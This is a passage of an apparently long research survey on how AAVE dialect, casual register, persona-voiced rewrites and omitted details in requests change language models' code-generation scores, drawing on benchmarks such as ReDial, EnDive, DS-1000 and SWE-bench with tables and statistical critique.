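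Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired AAVE speakers to rewrite whole coding tasks for *One Language, Many Gaps*. The speakers used wording that sounded natural to them and tried to keep the meaning the same. The resulting benchmark is called ReDial, short for Reasoning with Dialect Queries. By contrast, the edits in NLPerturbator mostly followed fixed rules, and the experiment on student prompts replaced one concept at a time.

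### How the speakers rewrote the tasks

ReDial contains 1,216 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt in standard English and one in AAVE. The pairs include all 164 HumanEval problems and 150 problems from the hand-checked part of MBPP. The other 902 pairs cover mathematics, logic and planning.

Lin and colleagues first edited the original problems. They turned the HumanEval problems from unfinished code into written requests for a function and corrected some imprecise descriptions. They also renamed every function `python_function` so that a model could not recognise a familiar problem by the function's name.

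A data vendor then recruited 13 annotators who described themselves as proficient speakers of AAVE. Those who rewrote the coding tasks had a background in computer science. The annotators could add or remove small connecting words and fillers, but had to leave numbers, units, variable names, data types and example calls unchanged. The annotation website blocked copying and pasting to discourage annotators from using a language model.

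The annotators read and edited each other's work to make sure the rewrites sounded natural. To check correctness, people who did not speak AAVE compared each rewrite with its original and sent it back if essential information had changed. GPT-4o then judged every pair three times, and a person rechecked any rewrite that GPT-4o judged invalid all three times. These checks are a better guarantee of equal meaning than NLPerturbator's.

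Despite the checks, the rewriting sometimes changed more than the dialect. One HumanEval problem asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. In the AAVE version, this becomes "we trynna see if any two of 'em numbers is closer to each other", and the threshold becomes "a number you give". The AAVE version also adds an explanation of the first example, where the answer is False "cuz ain't none of 'em numbers close enough".

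Some of these changes are dialect grammar, such as "ain't none". But the rewrite also opens with a greeting, adds "feel me?" and asks the model to "whip up" a function, which are features of casual conversation. A speaker could have made the same request in AAVE without the casual phrasing. At least in tasks like this one, ReDial therefore measures the combined effect of dialect and casual register. The rewrite also adds some explanation, which ought to help the model.

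### Results on the coding tasks

Lin and colleagues ran the models between September and December 2024. The first version of their paper covers 11 models, and the revised version, published as *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2025), adds OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model generated one answer per task at temperature zero, and the code had to pass the stricter tests that later researchers wrote for HumanEval and MBPP. The team gave the models each prompt either unchanged ("direct") or with an added instruction to think step by step, but tested o1 only with direct prompts.

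The table gives pass@1 on the 314 coding tasks for six of the models, calculated where necessary from the separate HumanEval and MBPP scores.

| Model | Direct: standard | Direct: AAVE | Step by step: standard | Step by step: AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.8% | 82.5% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 76.1% | 77.1% | 76.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 80.6% | 77.4% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4 | 74.2% | 72.3% | 72.3% | 60.8% |
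| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.6% | 65.3% | 72.3% | 65.3% |
| Phi-3-Small | 61.5% | 25.2% | 57.0% | 19.4% |
| Average of all models tested | 63.2% | 56.3% | 61.2% | 51.5% |

With direct prompts, the average fell by 6.9 percentage points, but much of this drop comes from Phi-3, a family of small Microsoft models. The three Phi-3 models account for two-thirds of the lost tasks, and Phi-3-Small alone accounts for 40%. Without the Phi-3 models, the average loss is 2.9 points. The median loss over all 13 models is 3.8 points.

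The four models with the best scores in standard English did almost as well in AAVE. Together, o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 solved 980 of 1,256 tasks in standard English and 978 in AAVE. The results with an added instruction to reason step by step don't fit the explanation that stronger models cope well with the dialect. With that instruction, all 12 models tested scored lower in AAVE than in standard English, and the average gap grew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from scoring 3.5 points higher in AAVE to 3.8 points lower, and GPT-4's loss grew from 1.9 points to 11.5.

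Some of the individual differences may be noise. With direct prompts, GPT-4o solved nine fewer tasks in AAVE, and Claude solved 11 more. Lin and colleagues do not report how many coding tasks changed in each direction. If 35 of the 314 results changed, the same 11% as in the 200-task example, McNemar's test would give p ≈ 0.18 for GPT-4o and p ≈ 0.09 for Claude. Llama 3.1's loss of 23 tasks is much harder to attribute to chance, and Phi-3-Small's loss of 114 is certainly not due to chance. Across all 1,216 tasks, the first paper found a significant loss for every model except Llama 3 8B.

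### Why Phi-3 and MBPP lost the most

Microsoft trained Phi-3 on carefully selected, textbook-like data. Lin and colleagues suggest that such selection removes dialect writing and leaves the models less able to handle it. Consistent with this, all three Phi-3 models lost more than 10 points on code. But Phi-3-Small lost 36 points on code and only 6.0 on mathematics and 0.6 on logic, so a general failure to understand AAVE can't explain its loss on code.

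The losses were also much larger on MBPP than on HumanEval. With direct prompts, the average model lost 10.6 points on MBPP and 3.5 on HumanEval. With the step-by-step instruction, it lost 15.0 on MBPP and 4.8 on HumanEval. This is surprising because each MBPP prompt includes tests, which should make the wording of the description matter less.

The models may instead have produced code in the wrong form. The tests call `python_function`, so a correct program under any other name fails all of them. The annotators also rewrote the sentence that specifies this name, and in the HumanEval example the result is slightly garbled (the function name "gotta python_function"). Because MBPP descriptions are so short, such instructions make up more of the prompt there. Testing this possibility would require reading the failed programs, but the paper's error analysis covers only mathematics.

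The models may also have seen the HumanEval and MBPP problems in standard English during training. Remembered solutions would raise the standard English score more than the AAVE score, even if the dialect itself caused no difficulty. Renaming the functions reduces this problem but does not remove it. A set of human rewrites in standard English would show how much rewording alone lowers scores, but ReDial does not include one.

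### Coding compared with mathematics, logic and planning

The same models were also tested on the other parts of ReDial, so their losses on code can be compared with their losses elsewhere. The mathematics problems are short word problems. In the logic problems, the model decides whether a conclusion follows from some premises. In the planning problems, the model is given the steps of a project, how long each takes and which must come first, and has to find the shortest total time.

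In one planning problem, a model has to work out how long it takes to make a video game. Learning to program takes 180 days. After that, learning a game language takes 60 days and learning a game engine takes 30, and the two can overlap. Writing the game takes 90 days and testing it takes 30. The answer is 180 + 60 + 90 + 30 = 360 days, because the engine can be learned during the 60 days spent on the language.

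The next table shows the change in score, in percentage points, when direct prompts changed from standard English to AAVE. (Some of the published summary tables appear to swap the labels for mathematics and logic, so these figures are calculated from the results on each source benchmark.)

| Model | Code | Mathematics | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | +0.6 | −2.3 | −6.4 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o | −2.9 | −0.3 | −5.0 | −47.1 |
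| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +3.5 | −4.0 | −7.5 | −16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −7.3 | +12.7 | −7.2 | −27.9 |
| Phi-3-Small | −36.3 | −6.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Average of all 13 models | −6.9 | −6.2 | −5.8 | −9.0 |

The average loss is similar across the four categories, but individual models differ widely. GPT-4o lost 47 points on planning and 3 on code, while Phi-3-Small lost 36 on code and none on planning, where it had solved only 6% of the problems before they were rewritten. A model's loss in one category therefore doesn't reliably predict its loss in another, so results on one coding benchmark may not carry over to others.

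Two of the largest changes also suggest that the scores depend on more than how well a model understands AAVE. GPT-4o's planning score fell from 78.3% to 31.2% with direct prompts, but only from 76.2% to 66.2% when it was told to think step by step. That instruction would probably not have helped so much if GPT-4o had not understood the AAVE text. More likely, GPT-4o often answered the direct AAVE prompts without working through the problem.

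In the other case, the score rose. On one of the two sets of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.0% in standard English and 92.0% in AAVE. The model is unlikely to handle AAVE better than standard English. The older Llama 3 70B scored 93.3% on the standard version, so something about the form of the standard prompts probably lowered Llama 3.1's score. Losses measured in AAVE could also come from the form of the prompts rather than the dialect.

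### Typing errors, injected grammar and rephrasing

Models see less AAVE than standard English in training, and unfamiliarity could explain the losses. To test this, Lin and colleagues compared AAVE with standard English that contained typing errors. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of N tokens, it is

exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N),

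where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 10 equally likely tokens.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the average perplexity was 9.4 on the standard prompts and 17.5 on the AAVE prompts. Researchers replaced, deleted and added characters in the standard prompts at increasing rates, up to 6%, until their perplexity passed that of the AAVE prompts. Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3-Medium still did worse on the AAVE prompts than on the misspelled ones, which suggests that unfamiliar text was not the only reason AAVE lowered their scores. Phi-3-Mini, the smallest of the three models tested, did better on the AAVE prompts than on the misspelled ones.

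These scores combine all four categories, so they are weaker evidence about code than they seem. Llama 3.1 70B solved 78 fewer tasks overall in AAVE. It solved 67 fewer planning tasks, 26 fewer logic tasks and 23 fewer code tasks, but 38 more mathematics tasks. Its result in the typing-error test may therefore depend mostly on planning. Code accounted for about half of Phi-3-Medium's loss.

Lin and colleagues also used rules to add words and grammar typical of AAVE to the standard prompts. The more of these features they added, the further scores fell, which is evidence that the dialect itself causes some of the drop. But even these prompts lowered scores less than the prompts written by AAVE speakers.

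As a remedy, they also asked the models to rephrase each prompt in standard English before answering. This generally raised scores on the AAVE prompts, though not to the level of the original prompts without the extra instruction. It also raised scores on prompts already in standard English, so part of the benefit probably came from simply restating the task. With the instruction, the models also tended to write longer answers, which cost more.

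Rephrasing sometimes introduced new mistakes. In one mathematics problem, GPT-4o changed the question from how many years two people had between them to how old one of them was. Coding requests carry the same risk, since a model that misstates a requirement will then write code for the wrong task.

### What this implies for automatic rewriting

The simplest explanation for these results is that rule-based rewriting misses much of what makes real dialect writing difficult for models. A rule can turn "is not" into "ain't", but it can't reorganise a request as a speaker would. If that explanation is right, experiments that use automatic edits, including those on casual language, underestimate the losses that users face.

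The speakers also changed more than the dialect. They added fillers and explanations, replaced technical words with everyday ones and occasionally made typing errors ("tehn" for "then"). Rule-based edits leave most of this out, so some of the extra harm may come from casual register, longer prompts or small changes in information rather than the dialect. The typing-error test can't distinguish these causes because it matches the texts only on perplexity.

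A better experiment would have the same speakers write each task in four ways: careful standard English, casual standard English, careful AAVE and casual AAVE. Comparing the careful and casual versions within one dialect would measure the effect of register, and comparing the dialects at the same level of formality would measure the effect of dialect. All four versions would be new, so no version would benefit from the model's memory of the original wording.

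Rewriting problems with a language model is less rigid than applying rules, but the results can be unreliable. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models tend to default to standard English, and that their attempts at AAVE often contain grammatical errors and reinforce stereotypes. A tested model might therefore score low on a rewritten problem because the imitation is flawed, or high only because the rewrite changed very little.

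The results of Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *EnDive*, illustrate the danger of changing too little. They had GPT-4o rewrite HumanEval, MBPP and ten other sets of tasks into AAVE and four more dialects, with three example sentences for each dialect. Native speakers rated a sample of the AAVE rewrites 6.28 out of 7 for faithfulness to the original. The team then discarded every rewrite whose BLEU score against its original was above 0.7, since it was too similar to test anything. This removed 84% of the AAVE versions of HumanEval and left only 26 problems. (HumanEval prompts contain a lot of code, which should stay the same, so the filter may have removed some good rewrites as well.)

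DeepSeek-V3 appeared to lose little with direct prompts. Its HumanEval score fell from 94.1% in Standard English to 92.3% in African American Vernacular English, and its MBPP score fell from 85.9% to 85.3%. But the HumanEval set has only 26 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.8 points. One run on 26 problems also can't produce a score of 94.1%, because 24 correct answers give 92.3% and 25 give 96.2%. That score must come from other problems or from an average over several runs, so the two HumanEval scores are not a clean paired comparison.

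With step-by-step prompts on MBPP, DeepSeek-V3 scored 86.5% on the AAVE versions and 74.3% on the standard ones. It scored 85.9% on the standard versions with direct prompts, so the 12-point gap comes from an unusually low standard score with step-by-step prompts, not from the dialect. The small losses in EnDive don't show that the larger ones in ReDial were wrong, because EnDive tested different models and used rewrites by GPT-4o instead of by AAVE speakers.

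### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of ReDial's coding tests on models from 2025 or 2026. The newest evidence on AAVE comes from the EnDive leaderboard, which includes Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With step-by-step prompts, that model averaged 88.9% in AAVE and 92.1% in standard English across all 12 sets of tasks. Only two of the sets involve code, and the leaderboard does not list them separately, so the gap of about 3 points may come entirely from other tasks, such as logic and reading comprehension.

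## Requests rewritten by language models to sound like different people

ReDial's human rewrites cover only one dialect. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used language models to rewrite each task in up to 1,200 voices. They gave the model a persona, a short description of a person, and told it to restate the task as that person would. This produces many writing styles with little effort, but the style of a teenager or a factory worker comes from the model rather than from a real person.

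### Different code may still be correct

Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026), in *Code Roulette*, measured how much a program changes when its prompt changes. They altered prompts with typos, synonyms and paraphrases, at rates from 0 to 100%. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, wrote five programs from each version. The team then used a measure called TSED to compare every program from the original prompt with every program from the altered one, and averaged the scores. TSED compares how two programs are built from statements and expressions, and ranges from 0 for completely different structures to 1 for the same structure.

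TSED does not measure whether the code works. Like BLEU, it can give a wrong program a higher score than a right one. For example, code for `split_bill` that wrongly gives the spare cent to the last person may differ from a correct version by only a few characters. Paleyes and colleagues say that they measured consistency and that later work should add functional tests.

Models also write different programs when the prompt stays the same. On 22 open-ended tasks written by the team, programs generated from the same unaltered prompt had a similarity of about 0.7, even at temperature zero. Changing 10% of the prompt lowered the similarity to just under 0.5, so more than half of the difference from identical code was already present without any change to the prompt.

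The June 2025 version of *Prompt Variability Effects On LLM Code Generation* adds an experiment with four personas: a junior software engineer, a principal software engineer, an astrophysicist and an English teacher who can't program. The team generated a prompt in each persona's voice for each of three tasks: a calculator, a bike shop's database and a program for accounting reports. They gave the prompts to ChatGPT and Claude and compared the code by eye.

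Both the requests and the resulting code differed a lot. The principal engineer's prompts mentioned large datasets and cloud deployment, and ChatGPT wrote a web application for the calculator. It wrote the junior engineer a couple of classes with some tests. The teacher asked for "the computer to write up a set of financial reports", and ChatGPT wrote no code. It explained how to send in the reports for processing, which is a fair reading of the request. The experiment suggests that people's backgrounds affect what they ask for. It can't show whether style affects the code, because the requests also contained different information and nobody ran tests.

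### Why the baseline should also be a rewrite

Truong and colleagues tried to keep the information in each request the same. They started with 100 personas from a public collection, such as a taxi driver or a museum educator, and added one of 12 attributes to each, such as "elderly", "college-graduate" or "Spanish native speaker". The rewriting model had to keep the key information and add nothing new, or refuse if it could not do both. A language model then checked whether the correct answer still followed from the rewritten text.

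They compared the results with those for the original requests and for a second rewrite in Standard American English. Any rewrite can lose a detail, disturb the formatting or keep the tested model from recognizing a problem it memorized in training. Suppose a model solves 40% of the original tasks, 34% after a standard-English rewrite and 31% after a rewrite in a teenager's voice. Comparing only with the original would attribute the whole drop of 9 percentage points to the teenager's voice, although 6 of them come from rewriting itself.

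The standard rewrite has a style of its own, however. The paper reports these averages for its reading-comprehension texts:

| | Original | Standard-English rewrite | Best personas | Worst personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US school grade needed to read the text | 8.8 | 11.9 | 11.5 | 8.1 |
| Words per sentence | 17.9 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 17.3 |

When the rewriting model put requests into standard English, it made them about three grade levels harder to read. Requests in the worst-performing personas stayed near the reading level of the original benchmark. The comparison is therefore between simple voices and unusually elaborate prose. A researcher would also need results on the original requests to learn how far results for casual users fall below a published benchmark score.

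The baseline also can't correct for losses specific to one voice. A model that imitates someone with little schooling may drop more technical detail than one that writes careful standard English.

### Results on data-science problems

Of the three benchmarks, only DS-1000 involves programming. It has 1,000 data-science problems to solve in Python. The others are CoQA, which has questions about a text, and CosmosQA, which tests common sense. Truong and colleagues evaluated ten open models with 1 to 109 billion parameters, then compared the best-scoring quarter of personas with the worst-scoring quarter.

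| Benchmark | Average gap, best to worst quarter | Scores of Qwen-3-32b |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 20% | 0.14 and 0.12 |
| CosmosQA | 11% | 0.78 and 0.73 |
| DS-1000 | 28% | 0.18 and 0.12 |

The paper's text calls these gaps percentage points, but they must be relative. Qwen's accuracy on DS-1000 fell by 6 points, a third of its score. A loss of that size would still matter to users.

Choosing the groups by their scores exaggerates the gap. If all 1,200 personas had the same true accuracy of 15%, luck alone could put the top quarter about 3 points above the bottom quarter on 1,000 problems. The effect is smaller here because the team ranked the personas on all three benchmarks together. Luck can't explain all the differences between personas, though. Fourteen personas fell in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models on every benchmark, whereas random rankings would produce about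 0.01 such personas on average.

Nine of the 14 personas had "less than high school" education and four were elderly. The worst personas used simpler sentences and more hedges (words such as "may" or "roughly" that express uncertainty). Truong and colleagues conclude that models favour formal, standardized writing. But all ten models received the same rewritten texts, so their agreement shows only that something in the texts caused the failures. The cause could have been style or the loss of a necessary fact, which would also have lowered every model's performance.

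The check on content is therefore crucial, and it is weakest for code. The team tested the checking models on 77 altered answers to CoQA questions. Qwen-3-32b accepted none of the wrong answers, but Gemma-3-27b, which supplied the main results, accepted 13%. The check makes sense for reading comprehension, where the text either says that the narrator first learned "thank you" or doesn't. But the answer to a DS-1000 problem is a program, and a description rarely implies one particular program. The checker would have to detect that a missing column name or an unstated rule for empty cells makes the tests impossible to pass.

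In the paper's example, one persona's version of a CoQA story changes "Shanghai" to "China", "iPad" to "tablet" and "last October" to "a while back", and omits the daughter's name. These changes don't affect the question about "thank you", but a similar change to a file name or a date in a programming task could make the code fail. Kim and colleagues told their rewriting model to copy such details exactly, whereas this paper's instruction was only to keep "the same key information".

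The evidence that style affects code is suggestive at best. The paper also simulates how a change of voice would affect the DS-1000 leaderboard and finds shifts of up to 19 places, but the simulation changes one model's score and keeps its competitors' scores fixed. Among the ten models tested, most moved by only one or two places.

### Wording associated with women and men

A narrower method is to specify the linguistic features to change. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) used GPT-4 to rewrite 427 real requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Of these, 200 were for emails, 200 for job applications, 27 for resignation letters and none for code. GPT-4 wrote two versions of each request. One had more features that linguists associate with women: hedges, tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" and "our", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other removed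 hedges and tag questions and used "I" and "my".

Across four models, the women-associated wording generally led to answers that were easier to read and used shorter words. GPT-4's answers were also less formal. On a formality scale based on the mix of nouns, verbs and other word types, its emails scored 60.2 after the women-associated wording and 63.1 after the men-associated wording. The word count differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails, although the abstract also describes the answers as shorter.

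Simpler answers aren't necessarily worse. When GPT-4 judged 103 pairs of its own answers for how competent the writer seemed, it rated 67 pairs as ties. It rated the answer to the men-associated wording higher in 25 pairs and the other answer higher in 11. The pairs included only some of the job applications and resignation letters, so the result is preliminary.

A bigger problem is that the two versions were not equally realistic. Three people rated prompts for realism from 1 to 5. Real prompts averaged 4.37 and the rewrites 3.84, but the men-associated rewrites scored 4.33 and the women-associated ones only 3.35. The experiment therefore partly compares natural requests with unnatural ones. For example, tag questions appear in fewer than 1% of the real WildChat sentences the team examined, but the rewritten email requests averaged one for every two prompts.

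Some of the added words also change the content. One student wrote that most of a homework assignment was correct, but in the rewrite the student "sort of" did most of it correctly, and the words "I believe" were added. Adding such words to a coding request could turn a requirement into a suggestion. For example, if "Give the leftover cents to the first people" became "maybe we could give the leftover cents to the first people?", `split_bill` could handle the cents differently and still fit the request.

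### Does the model respond to the person or to the words?

A model might infer who is writing and adjust its answer to suit that person, as adults do when they use shorter words and sentences with children. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) hypothesizes that a model writes more complex language for a user it represents as an expert. Some developers build in such adjustment deliberately. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that estimates a user's expertise from phrasing and typing rhythm and adapts the answer. The paper warns that wrong guesses could systematically disadvantage people who write or type in unusual ways.

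Simplifying code may not lower its score, since a plain loop can pass the same tests as a compact expression. The score would fall only if the model also left out something the tests check. In the bike-shop task, the databases for both software engineers had a password field, but those for the teacher and the astrophysicist did not. A small omission like that could lower the score, but it may not be due to writing style, since the requests also differed in content.

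A simpler explanation is that the model partly copies the register of the request. Van Koevering and Field argue against this because the properties of a prompt explained little of the variation between answers. In emails, the prompt's formality explained only 3.7% of the variation in the answer's formality. But a weak relationship across individual answers doesn't rule out copying. The two kinds of prompt differed by 15 points on the formality scale and their answers by about 3, so copying a fifth of the difference between prompts would produce the whole gap between answers.

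They also added an instruction to sign the document with a typical woman's or man's name. The name had virtually no effect, while the wording still did. The paper suggests that models may use wording as a proxy for gender. If they did, one would expect a name to matter as well, so the result fits better with a direct response to the words. (The name belongs to whoever signs the document, though, and a model may not assume that this is the user.)

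*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of identity by stating it in the prompt and leaving the task unchanged. (This is a different Gupta from the one who worked on EnDive.) The prompt told the model that it was assisting a developer with a certain nationality, gender and level of experience. The team compared 18 such descriptions with a neutral prompt on problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of competition tasks.

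Gemini 2.5 Pro's solve rate fell by an average of 1.54 percentage points when the prompt described the user. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, improved by 3.4% to 5.7% with each of the 18 descriptions. This suggests that adding any description changed how GPT-OSS worked, since a reaction to particular identities should make some descriptions help and others harm. A description of the same length with no demographic details would have been a better baseline, just as a rewrite should be compared with another rewrite.

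The models referred to the user's described background in up to 70% of their reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer), although it was irrelevant to the tasks. A casual message gives much weaker clues about the writer than these descriptions do, so the effect of inferred identity on code correctness is probably smaller than these differences, but none of these studies measured it directly.

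*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) uses a similar design for HumanEval problems, placing a short introduction in the persona's voice before the original text. This preserves the task's information, but also its formal wording.

*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) gave a persona to the model rather than the user, so its results are weak evidence about how models respond to users who write like librarians. When Claude Opus was told that it was a research librarian, its average correctness on 12 coding tasks fell from 0.92 to 0.67. It wrote no code in 12 of 60 answers, which could account for most of the drop.

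### How informality appears inside a model

Models appear to represent informality internally as more than a list of slang words. *A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model, using words with both a literal and a slang meaning. "Sick" is literal in "I'd better go home before I'm sick" but slang when it praises a car. Because the word is the same, the register can be identified only from context.

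They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many features, each of which is active for only some inputs. For every feature they calculated

Δ = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal).

A feature that is active in 60% of slang uses and 10% of literal uses has a Δ of 0.5. The team listed the 100 features with the highest Δ in English, Hebrew and Russian. At the deeper of the two layers they examined, ten features were on all three lists. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 features and the maximum was 7, so chance is very unlikely to explain an overlap of ten.

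They then tested whether these features influence what the model writes. They averaged the features' directions into a single vector v and added it to the model's internal state h at each step:

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α should make the text more casual and a negative α more formal. In six languages not used to find the features, including Japanese and Amharic, average formality on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.548 at α = −150 to 0.245 at α = 100. GPT-4o mini assigned the scores, which agreed only moderately with human ratings (r = 0.62).

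This could explain how a casual request leads to a casual answer, but it doesn't show that the model infers a person's education or skill, or that its code gets worse. Kialy and colleagues studied one model, used slang as a stand-in for informal language in general, and did not test accuracy on any task. A direct test would keep a coding prompt unchanged, strengthen or weaken these features, and run the resulting programs against the same tests. If pass@1 stayed the same while the explanations became more casual, the model's internal representation of informality would affect tone but not correctness.

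### Are the generated voices stereotypes?

A model asked to write like someone without a high-school diploma relies on its own picture of how such people write. In the CoQA example, the persona writes that the neighbour's daughter "talks English good". Few real people would put all of the example's misspellings and nonstandard forms into one paragraph, and many people who left school early write carefully. If models fail on these texts, they may be failing on an exaggerated imitation of how these people write.

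Truong and colleagues reply that the personas are a tool for producing varied text and do not represent how any group writes. In their view, the experiment tests how models respond to their own assumptions about language. They also call for studies with human participants.

This reply works if the aim is to find inputs that make a model fail. A benchmark can be too narrow even if nobody writes exactly like the generated personas. But the paper also advises developers to choose models according to their "target user population" and warns of unequal access to AI. Those conclusions depend on the personas writing like real users, and the paper doesn't claim that they do. The nine personas with little schooling therefore can't show how well models serve real people with little schooling.

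This objection applies less to Van Koevering and Field because they took their features from linguistic research and confirmed that all of them occur in real prompts. They also point out that the results apply to anyone who uses these features, whatever their gender. Still, the low realism of the women-associated rewrites suggests that GPT-4 exaggerated the features.

More precise instructions might reduce the problem. Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, warn that loose descriptions of a style can confuse style with content and so change the meaning. When they had a model analyse the linguistic features of a sample text before imitating them, its rewrites preserved meaning better. A researcher who used real casual requests as the samples would not need to describe a person. Truong and colleagues avoided detailed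 style instructions because these limit variety, but preserving the task matters more than having 1,200 voices when measuring how formality affects code.

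## Short requests that leave information out

When Kim and colleagues rewrote benchmark issues in a casual style without removing any information, coding agents solved about as many as before. But real casual requests contain much less information than benchmark issues, and the missing information does far more harm than the style.

### What users leave out

Kim and colleagues divided the information in bug reports into five kinds: the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the fault, the environment (such as the operating system and software versions) and anything else, such as links or dates. They divided the information in feature requests into three: the feature, the motivation for it and anything else. They then checked which kinds appeared in 718 real requests, each taken from the first message of a session with a coding agent, and in the issues of SWE-bench Verified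 and SWE-bench Pro.

| Information | Real requests | Benchmark issues |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bugs: reproduction steps | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bugs: environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Bugs: anything else | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Features: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Features: anything else | 29.6% | 53.4% |

Nearly every request in both groups states the problem or the requested feature, but 64.2% of the real requests state nothing else, compared with 2.5% of the benchmark issues. The real requests still average 1,427 characters, probably because some users paste in code or long error messages, so length is a poor guide to whether a request is complete.

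These counts may understate how much users tell an agent over a whole session, because a user who expects a conversation can add missing details later.

### Seven models with realistic requests

The team then gave agents 381 benchmark tasks with only as much information as real users provide. About three-quarters of the new requests contained just the problem or the feature, and the others added context such as links. One request reads, in full, "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." Seven models attempted every task with the original issue and, separately, with the realistic request.

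| Model | Original issues | Realistic requests | Change on bug fixes | Change on new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −10.4 pp | −5.5 pp |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −9.2 pp | −4.1 pp |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −11.8 pp | −4.2 pp |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −7.6 pp | −2.5 pp |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −9.4 pp | −6.0 pp |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −10.2 pp | −0.5 pp |
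| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −5.2 pp | −2.8 pp |

Every model did worse, by 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points and by 6.4 on average. The average loss was 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on new features.

The realistic requests were also casual, so these losses combine the effects of casual style and missing information. For the two DeepSeek and two MiMo models, the casual rewrites that kept all the information changed the average on bug fixes by 0.0 pp, while the realistic requests lowered it by 9.8 pp. Missing information therefore explains nearly all of that loss. On new features, the casual rewrites lowered the average by 1.8 pp and the realistic requests by about 4.5 pp, so style could account for a good part of that smaller loss, unless the 1.8 pp is noise.

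Some models also changed rank. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus. Kim and colleagues tested its gain relative to Qwen and found p = 0.040. This is weak evidence, because seven models form 21 pairs, and about one of them would shift this much by chance. With realistic requests, the two models are half a point apart. The test also didn't include the strongest models of 2026, which may handle missing information better.

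### Removing one kind of information at a time

To find out which omissions matter, the team started with complete casual requests and removed one kind of information after another. The table gives the four models' average resolution rate on 192 bug fixes, calculated from the published results.

| Information in the request | Average resolution rate |
|---|---|
| All five kinds | 56.2% |
| Without the additional context | 54.5% |
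| Also without the environment | 55.2% |
| Also without the reproduction steps | 54.4% |
| Also without the desired behaviour (problem only) | 46.4% |

The first three removals together lowered the resolution rate by 1.8 percentage points. Removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered it by another 8.0 points, and this drop was significant for each of the four models. The order of removal doesn't seem to matter much. In further runs with the two DeepSeek models, adding the description of the desired behaviour raised the resolution rate by 6.4 to 10.4 points, whatever other information the request contained.

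However, an ordinary user's sentence about what should happen may add less than 8 percentage points. Kim and colleagues merged SWE-bench Pro's lists of requirements into the issues before sorting the content. For tasks from that benchmark, removing the desired behaviour probably also removed details written specifically to make the tests fair.

For 101 of the bug fixes the team considered, the original issue did not describe the environment, so they copied the description from the container in which the agent works. The agent can look up those facts with a command or two, which explains why removing the description causes only a small loss.

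Removing the motivation from feature requests lowered performance by 3.4 pp on average. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 7.1 pp, the only significant loss, and the other three models lost 1.8 to 2.8 pp. The 95% interval for the average effect just excludes zero, but the team's own test across repositories gives p = 0.076, so it is unclear how much the motivation helps in general. The motivation can settle details that the request leaves open. For example, a user who wants an export button "so our accountant can open it in Excel" has also narrowed down the file format. The effect is probably smaller than that of removing the desired behaviour from bug reports because a feature request already describes what the software should do.

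### A casual request with the key requirement

Suppose a shop's website computes the average rating of a product with this function:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

If a product has no reviews, the list is empty, and the function crashes because it divides by zero. One user reports the fault formally:

> The function `average_rating` raises a `ZeroDivisionError` when it receives an empty list. To reproduce the error, open the page of any product without reviews. The environment is Python 3.12 on Ubuntu 24.04. Please correct this defect.

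Another user writes:

> average_rating blows up if nobody's reviewed the product yet, just return None then

The formal report contains the problem, the reproduction steps and the environment, but not the desired behaviour. A programmer could stop the crash by making the function return 0, return `None` or raise a clearer error. Suppose the hidden tests require `None` for an empty list and 4.5 for the ratings 4 and 5. If an agent given the formal report makes the function return 0 for an empty list in six of ten attempts and `None` in the other four, its pass@1 is 0.4. The casual message allows only one repair, so an agent that follows it passes every time.

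Casual writing would appear to help in an experiment that compared these two messages, but adding "The function should return `None` for an empty list" to the formal report would remove the difference.

### Incomplete descriptions of short functions

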